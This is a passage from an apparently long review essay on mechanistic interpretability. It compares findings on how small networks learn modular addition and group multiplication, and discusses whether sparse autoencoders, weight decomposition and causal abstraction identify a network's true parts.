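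The more relevant result for the mosaic view is that GPT-J's helix, neurons and heads fit together in places, and that researchers can use the mismatches to decide what to look for next. This is evidence that parts found by different methods can belong to one mechanism, but even a perfect fit would not be evidence that the same arrangement occurs in another task or model. Lindsey and colleagues call their own cases "existence proofs" and say that the limits of their tools biased the selection. While browsing examples, they noticed that Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume. Researchers would need to compare tasks systematically to learn how common such reuse is.

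## Controlled experiments: small networks trained on arithmetic

The studies of GPT-J and Haiku left gaps partly because nobody can examine every part of a large language model on every input. Researchers can come close to this with a one- or two-layer network trained on a single mathematical task. They can test every possible input, fit a formula to each neuron, and train hundreds of copies from different random starting points. These experiments therefore give the clearest evidence on whether networks that behave alike share a mechanism or only a more abstract pattern.

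### Addition on a circle

Most of this work uses modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a number $p$, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. If $p = 59$, then 30 + 40 is 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo $p = 113$. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

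The trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, so counting from 0 to $p$ takes one round the circle $k$ times. The network adds the angles for $a$ and $b$, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that follows

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This is the "Clock" algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. For example, with $p = 59$, $k = 1$, $a = 30$, $b = 40$ and $c = 11$, $a + b - c$ is 59, so the angle is one full turn and the score is 1, the highest possible. But the wrong answer 12 scores 0.994, so a little noise could rank it above 11.

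The network solves this by adding the scores from several circles. The next table uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which a network with $p = 59$ learned in a later experiment. The table assumes that all three have equal weight.

| Answer to 30 + 40 | $k = 3$ | $k = 17$ | $k = 44$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 18 | −0.62 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
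| 31 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.9 |

Each wrong answer here nearly ties with 11 on one circle but does worse on the others. No wrong answer totals more than 2.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. The evidence from different parts of the network also fits together as Craver would want. The same five frequencies appear in the vectors for the input numbers and in the weights that connect neurons to answers, and each neuron mostly responds to a single frequency.

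Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually formed the circular mechanism while its accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy improved suddenly later, as training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation in which grokking is a competition between the two mechanisms, which differ in efficiency when training penalises large weights. A network can therefore get every training question right for a while using a method quite different from the one it ends up with.

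### Clocks and pizzas

The network stores angles as sines and cosines, so to add them it needs trigonometric identities like the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J. These identities multiply a sine or cosine that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. A neuron cannot do this in one step, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it moves by its attention weights.

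In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that ability. They trained two networks with $p = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one whose heads always gave every position the same weight. Both learned circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the first used something like the clock, while the second used a method they call the pizza.

The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are their positions, then

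$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

The part in brackets gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. With $k = 1$, the numbers 30 and 40 are at 183° and 244°, and their midpoint is in the direction 213.6°. Doubling this gives 427°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 67°, the position of 11.

The numbers 5 and 6 also add up to 11, but their midpoint lies at 33.6°, exactly opposite. The network must therefore treat opposite directions as the same answer, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. It can do this with absolute values, because for any angle $t$, the difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, which has the same value for opposite directions. Two neurons can compute an absolute value together, one active when a quantity is positive and the other when it is negative,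 so the pizza method doesn't need multiplication.

The pizza's score has an extra factor that the clock's lacks:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With $k = 1$, it is about 0.86 for 30 and 40. For 0 and 29, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, it is about 0.03. All the scores for that pair shrink to about 3% of their usual size, so a little noise can change which answer scores highest. A pizza on one circle should therefore fail on pairs that are nearly opposite, whereas a clock's errors should not depend on the gap between the two numbers.

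Several circles compensate for this because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not opposite on all the others.

| Pair | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 17$ | $k = 44$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0 and 29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The pair 30 and 40 would be easy for a pizza network that used only frequency 1 and almost impossible for one that used only frequency 3. A pizza network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 can rely mainly on frequency 17 for both pairs.

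Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain gaps between the numbers. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The network had three further circles on which some of the difficult pairs became neighbours, and with all six it made no mistakes. The clock network needed only three circles for perfect accuracy, and its accuracy did not depend on the gap. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

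They also trained many networks that mixed ordinary and uniform attention in different proportions. The networks tended to learn pizzas when the share of ordinary attention was low and clocks when it was higher, and wider networks needed a larger share to learn clocks. Some networks may use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

These results pose a problem for the strong form of the universality claim. The two networks were trained on the same data and had almost the same architecture and the same accuracy, yet they seemed to work differently. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for future work. The test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may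 have had slightly imperfect circles.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm they propose is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a modular sum into smaller ones.

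Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the sum is 60 + 41. The total, 101, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to one coset, the set of numbers from 0 to 90 that share that remainder. The two cosets have only the number 10 in common, so the answer must be 10.

A network cannot do exactly this with a modulus of 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with *approximate* cosets, whose members are close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with frequency 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, since 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron that favours 11 on this circle therefore favours 4 and 18 nearly as much. The neighbours of 11 are 31 and 50 on the circle with frequency 3, and 7 and 15 on the circle with frequency 44. Each circle leaves a different set of likely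 answers, and only 11 scores highly on all three.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that the scores are sums of cosines, as above, with $m$ frequencies chosen at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59. A modulus of 3,481, which is 59 times as large, needs only seven. The exact theorem also works with few parts, because the number of factors of $n$ grows at most with its logarithm.

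The researchers tested the account on transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with uniform attention, and plain networks of neurons. The networks had one to four layers and were trained with various settings on prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In the first layer of every design, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a simple wave in $a$ plus a simple wave in $b$ with the same frequency. In many of the networks, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which has several factors, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that divide the numbers into exact cosets.

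This evidence is far broader than either earlier study had, and it establishes that quite different networks share several features, but it is less clear whether they share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. Instead, networks often learned one frequency that matched a factor of the modulus and several that did not, and neurons with either kind of frequency worked in much the same way. The researchers then widened the idea of a coset to include both. Their definition does not limit how many steps an approximate coset can extend round the circle, so any neuron that is active on one stretch of the circle qualifies. Most of the empirical content is in the waves and the number of frequencies, rather than in the term "approximate coset".

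The abstraction also leaves out how a network combines $a$ with $b$. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the abstraction to a standard graph-search procedure, which programmers can write using different data structures. They could not determine how many neurons each frequency requires. They also found that neurons in the later layers of transformers often need a more complicated formula than neurons in the first layer.

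### Whether networks use the clock at all

Several of the same researchers soon made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, and that networks with ordinary attention use much the same geometry as the pizza.

They examine all the neurons with a given frequency as a group. If neuron $i$ responds to simple waves, its input is

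$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_i) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi'_i)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers and $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the possible inputs fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group depends on both sines and both cosines separately, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One can turn the torus into the disc by adding its coordinates in pairs.

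Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and each network produced a disc. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks of four designs. The two kinds of transformer mostly produced discs, while a plain network that received the vectors for $a$ and $b$ side by side produced a torus. They conclude that all four designs use the same family of shapes, and that Zhong and colleagues' networks are not a counterexample to universality.

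The evidence for discs is strong, but the conclusion that the clock never occurs depends on the assumption of simple waves. A clock requires products of the two numbers' sines and cosines, and the assumption excludes it because a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$ contains no products. This matters for networks with ordinary attention, where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons also respond to a wave in $a + b$, which they attribute to attention being a weak source of non-linearity. Their comparisons also still show differences between the two kinds of transformer. The difference in the neurons' shifts is small but statistically significant. The difference is large on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which tests whether the two inputs affect the scores symmetrically.

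Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may arise because the two groups examined different quantities. McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' activations, after the non-linear function. That function can create products of waves from a simple sum.

Researchers in 2026 still describe the solution in different ways. Barez and colleagues follow Nanda and colleagues in saying that grokked networks add by using trigonometric identities. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the circular arrangement of numbers is a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Even this is hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that many networks had no circles.

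### Networks that combine rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with another, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and combining three elements in order gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The rearrangements of five objects also form a group, $S_5$, with 120 elements. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the result usually depends on the order.

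In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two elements, $a$ and $b$, of the same group, and did this for several groups. They proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. On their account, a network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and multiplies them. For each possible answer $c$, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for $c$ and uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, as the score. If $c$ is right, the matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace.

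For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is

$$2\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Nanda and colleagues' formula for adding numbers is therefore a special case of a method that works for every finite group, and this is the kind of unification that Levy wants.

Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in the input and output weights of a network trained on $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects. One is a single number that shows whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Further networks used the same general method but differed in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

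Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and on rearrangements of six objects, and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found almost no sign of the matrices or of matrix multiplication, except for the representation that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Instead, over 99% of the neurons responded to cosets. One coset of $S_5$, for example, contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the last place.

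A neuron can help to detect whether the combined rearrangement moves the first object to the last place. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the first object to place $m$, and the second moves whatever is in place $m'$ to the last place. The combination moves the first object to the last place only if $m = m'$. The neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the value of place $m'$ from that of place $m$. The result is zero if the places match, so if the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the first object to the last place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

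A single neuron gives an incomplete test because it is also inactive when the result is negative. The network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed, and together the two compute an absolute value, much as in the pizza algorithm. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that networks would work even better with an absolute value in place of the neurons' usual non-linear function. This change reduced the average loss across 128 networks from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Reversing the signs of the contributions from both inputs made no difference, as expected from this account, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

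### Why one reading displaced the other

Both explanations fitted the scores because they predict nearly the same ones, so researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether the network multiplied matrices or counted cosets. In the simplest representation of $S_5$, each rearrangement is a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, and the trace counts the objects that stay in place. When one combines $a$ and $b$ and then undoes $c$, an object stays in place if the combination and $c$ send it to the same position. The trace therefore counts the objects that the combination and $c$ send to the same position, which equals the number of cosets described above that contain both.

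Evidence from inside the network could distinguish the coset account from the representation account. Neurons took only a few values, one for each coset, and an absolute value worked better than the usual activation function. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect either result. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. Neurons for closely related cosets had almost uncorrelated output weights, although under the representation account these neurons would often belong to the same circuit. Even so, Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to work out why the two studies disagreed.

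Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) keep parts of both readings in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the networks learn small sets of vectors, and that the matrices of a representation only rearrange the vectors within each set. For rearrangements of four objects, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. For rearrangements of five objects ($S_5$), one consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

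Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$, from one of these sets. For inputs $x$ and $y$, its activation is

$$\text{ReLU}\big[\,b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\,\big]$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix for an element, $a$ is now a fixed vector that all the neurons in the circuit share, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $\rho(x)$ only swaps the vectors around, the first term can take just a few values. All the rearrangements that give it the same vector form a coset, which accounts for what Stander and colleagues saw. The representation explains why the cosets fit together as they do. The network does not need to multiply $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$, however, because each neuron just subtracts one number from another.

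This account incorporates the earlier ones by adding detail, whereas McCracken and colleagues unified the clock and the pizza by describing both more abstractly. They also hope to cover rearrangements, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that networks learn circuits based on approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test any groups between the extremes of modular addition and rearrangements.

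### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. This method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. A program computes the percentage from the network's weights and a proposed explanation. The proof must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can lower the percentage but never raise it above the network's true accuracy.

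Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but for $S_5$ that means checking 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should offer a shortcut. Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation perfectly, then calculates how far the right answer leads in that network and how much the real network's scores could differ. If the right answer leads by 3 points and each score differs by at most 1, the real network must also be right. The explanation saves time because its symmetries let the program check many inputs together.

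For 45% of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on $S_5$, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times as fast as trying every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This test is demanding, and it compares explanations more clearly than asking which one sounds more complete. But Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for all the explanations, including their competitors', so a cleverer proof might have produced a better guarantee from the earlier ones.

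A low guarantee is also harder to interpret than a high one, because it could mean that the explanation is incomplete for that network or only that the calculation overestimates the possible errors. *Compact Proofs* identifies this overestimation as a major obstacle. Small deviations from an explanation often follow no pattern, so a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all add up, even when in practice they mostly cancel.

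Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour the method because it rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple, measuring simplicity by the proof's running time. It does not directly reward unification, since an explanation of one network could yield an excellent proof and still not help explain another. Wu and colleagues' result is relevant to Levy's view because the same explanation gave strong guarantees for many separately trained networks, although not for most of them.

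### How much detail a shared pattern needs

The clock and the pizza combine two numbers in different ways, so anyone comparing them at that level of detail would call them different mechanisms. They look similar only in a description that leaves out how they combine the numbers and mentions circles, waves and a small number of frequencies. Such an abstract description could also make unlike mechanisms look alike, which raises the problem of deciding when two explanations count as the same.

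We can judge the abstract description by the experimental results it predicts. In the earlier example with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the answer 11 leads 31 by about 1.1 points. Removing the circle with frequency 17 cuts the lead to 0.14, because 11 and 31 are close together on both remaining circles. A clock and a pizza should then both start to confuse these answers. The shared pattern therefore explains something about both networks. It also excludes some methods, such as memorising every sum, which would give a network no reason to confuse 11 with 31 in particular.

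But the abstract description can't be used to predict which *questions* a network will get wrong. Many pairs of numbers add up to 11. A pizza with few circles should do worst on pairs whose numbers lie nearly opposite each other, while a clock should do equally well on all of them. Predicting or repairing a particular network's mistakes requires the detail that McCracken and colleagues leave out. Both descriptions can be correct, and a claim that two networks "use the same algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these predictions it supports.

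### From small networks to large ones

Patterns may recur less often in other networks than in these small ones. Stander and colleagues list several advantages they had over anyone studying a real model: they could test every input, the network was small, and mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly. Modular addition also has so much symmetry that waves are a natural solution to it. Most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a joke is rude, has no comparable mathematical structure that would lead different networks to the same solution.

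Even in modular addition, the solution a network learns depends on seemingly minor choices. McCracken and colleagues report that a plain network with one hidden layer learns every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59) if it receives each number as a fixed code. If the network can learn its own vectors for the numbers, or has more layers, it uses only a few frequencies. They do not know why. A pattern that changes this much with the form of the input might not appear in a model that has thousands of other tasks to learn.

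Some of it seems to survive, since the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied also place numbers on circles. But a newer result suggests that large models may use these circles in ways that small ones would not reveal. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model handles months, weekdays and hours with the same base-10 machinery it uses for ordinary addition, whereas the small networks might lead one to expect separate circles of 12, 7 and 24. A network that learned only to add months could not have shown this, because it would have had no other kind of addition to reuse.

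## Tests of uniqueness: whether a network has one correct set of parts

Researchers must be able to identify the same machinery in both tasks to claim that Llama-3.1-8B uses the machinery of addition to work out months. The flat view needs parts that researchers can recognise in another task or network, while the mosaic view needs parts that several teams can agree they are all studying. But researchers choose the parts, and more than one choice might fit the evidence. Two teams could then each complete a mosaic of the same network with pieces that don't match the other team's.

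### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is one reason to doubt that the choice is obvious. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three features, A, B and C, by directions 120° apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The two numbers are the neurons' activations when only that feature is active, at strength 1. These neurons can have negative activations, unlike the simplest kind. A later neuron can read off a feature if it uses the two numbers in that feature's direction as its weights and replaces negative totals with zero.

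| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active, too weak when two are, and zero when all three are, because the features cancel out. Two neurons can therefore represent three features as long as the features rarely occur together.

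Ablating single neurons in this layer will not isolate any feature. Ablating neuron 1 removes A completely but also weakens B and C to three quarters of their strength. Ablating neuron 2 leaves A unchanged but makes B and C indistinguishable, since both then give the activations (−0.5, 0).

The "neuron level" and the "feature level" are better understood as two descriptions of the same activations, one by neuron and one by direction. Features do not contain neurons in the way that layers contain heads, since neuron 1 takes part in all three features, and B and C are spread over the same two neurons. If representing B is treated as an activity to which both neurons contribute, they could be placed one of Craver's levels below it. But that ranking would hold only for B, and the same neurons would also be components of representing C, so it would not divide the whole network into a neuron level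 and a feature level.

Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in brains. Researchers could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those details.

The activations also don't determine which features are active. If A has strength 1 and B and C have strength 2, the activations are (−1, 0), the same as when B and C have strength 1 and A is absent. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. Knowing the three directions is therefore not enough to recover the strengths without a further assumption, usually that few features are active at once.

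### What sparse autoencoders optimise

SAEs build this assumption into their training. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

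The first term measures the reconstruction error. $S(f)$ grows as more features are active or as they become stronger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features at each token. Neither version accounts for how the network later uses the activations.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn those six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn all nine combinations and use just one, "blue square". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger SAE is sparser, so training favours it even though the network never represents a blue square as a single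 feature.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs trained on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the feature carries. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

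Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Other features in the larger SAEs were refinements of features in the smaller ones, and some resembled several of those features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble features for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions that a first had learned. This "meta-SAE" expressed each of the 49,152 original features as a sum of about four features from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with capital E. Given a description of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original feature from five options 73% of the time.

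This is good evidence that the larger features are not basic, but it doesn't show that the smaller ones are. The smaller features explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, and they came from the same kind of training, which also rewards merging. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

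### Training the same autoencoder again

Even in SAEs of the same size, the learned features depend on the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its match had nearly the same direction, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back.

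The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training for longer increased the overlap, but making the SAEs larger reduced it, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were approaching a true list of features. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other SAE was unrelated to citations. A researcher who found this feature after training only one SAE would have had no hint that a second run might miss it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

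Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that do not come back. This is the study that Hu and colleagues cite when they suggest looking for what stays the same. The team trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated the chance that a given feature reappears in another run:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs that contain a close match for feature } i}{95}$$

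About 52% of the features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). These features look more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' output directions.

Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for how rarely unstable features are active. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

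The unstable features still shared some structure. As a group they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions in which they varied in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Two SAEs can thus find the same plane but represent it with different axes. To test whether this could cause instability, the team built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

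Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. The shared subspace takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it is much less informative than knowing the feature's direction. Their main experiments used TopK SAEs. An SAE trained with the older kind of penalty had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

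A feature that reappears in every run may still not be one that the network uses. In the example of coloured shapes, every large SAE might learn "blue square" because the training objective favours it. Agreement between runs shows that a result does not depend on the random starting point, but the objective is the same in every run and could produce the same error each time.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

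Other researchers look for parts in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to search if training encodes mechanisms in them, especially since methods based on activations have not produced a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method was too expensive for anything but toy models, because every component was as big as the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) makes this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately into much simpler pieces:

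$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the input extends in the direction $v_c$ and adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to the output. Researchers can then group pieces that tend to be active together.

The requirement to use few pieces matters because any matrix can be split in many ways. Take a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged. It can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, or into a piece that copies the input's component along (1, 1) and a piece that copies its component along (1, −1). Both pairs add up exactly to the original matrix. If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split needs both pieces every time and the second needs only one, so the method should choose the second. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), it should choose the first. The parts therefore depend on the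 data as well as the weights.

By 2026 researchers had a version of the method that worked on a small but complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a matrix into pieces that can outnumber its rows or columns, so that it can separate mechanisms in superposition. Unlike standard mathematical ways of splitting a matrix, it groups directions by their effects on the rest of the network. It also decomposes attention layers, which has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders. The researchers think their results cast some doubt on whether most other methods find subnetworks that faithfully reproduce the model. In online discussion of the paper, one commenter was unsure whether the method could yet separate two circuits that are often active together, although in theory it should be able to.

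Weight components avoid some of the problems of SAEs because researchers select them by whether the network can work without them. They could still be just one of several good decompositions. To count as the network's own parts, they would have to reappear when researchers repeat the procedure from a different random starting point, a test that SAE features only partly pass.

The two approaches can at least check each other. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), one can think of a weight component as detecting one direction in the activations and writing another, on the inputs where it matters. If an SAE has found the right features before and after a matrix, the matrix's components should mostly connect those features. Weight decomposition also shows some agreement with older work on whole heads. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* notes that an earlier weight decomposition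 picked out the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction gives a formal way to tell whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, whatever its units are. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for the field, to keep explanations from becoming plausible but untested stories.

The definition uses a map $\tau$ that takes each state of the network to a state of the algorithm, so that certain activations count as a certain value of a variable. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm:

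$$\tau\big(\text{network under intervention } I\big) = \text{algorithm under the matching intervention } \omega(I)$$

In addition, every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, so that the algorithm has no idle variables.

For example, suppose that an algorithm takes three numbers, computes $S = a + b$, and outputs $S \times c$. A small network has two neurons with inputs

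$$h_1 = a + b + c, \qquad h_2 = a + b - c$$

The network squares $h_1$ and $h_2$ and outputs $(h_1^2 - h_2^2)/4$. This equals $(a+b)c$, so the network and the algorithm always give the same output. To test whether the network also computes $S$ as an intermediate step, we can map $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ to $S$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ to $c$, and then intervene.

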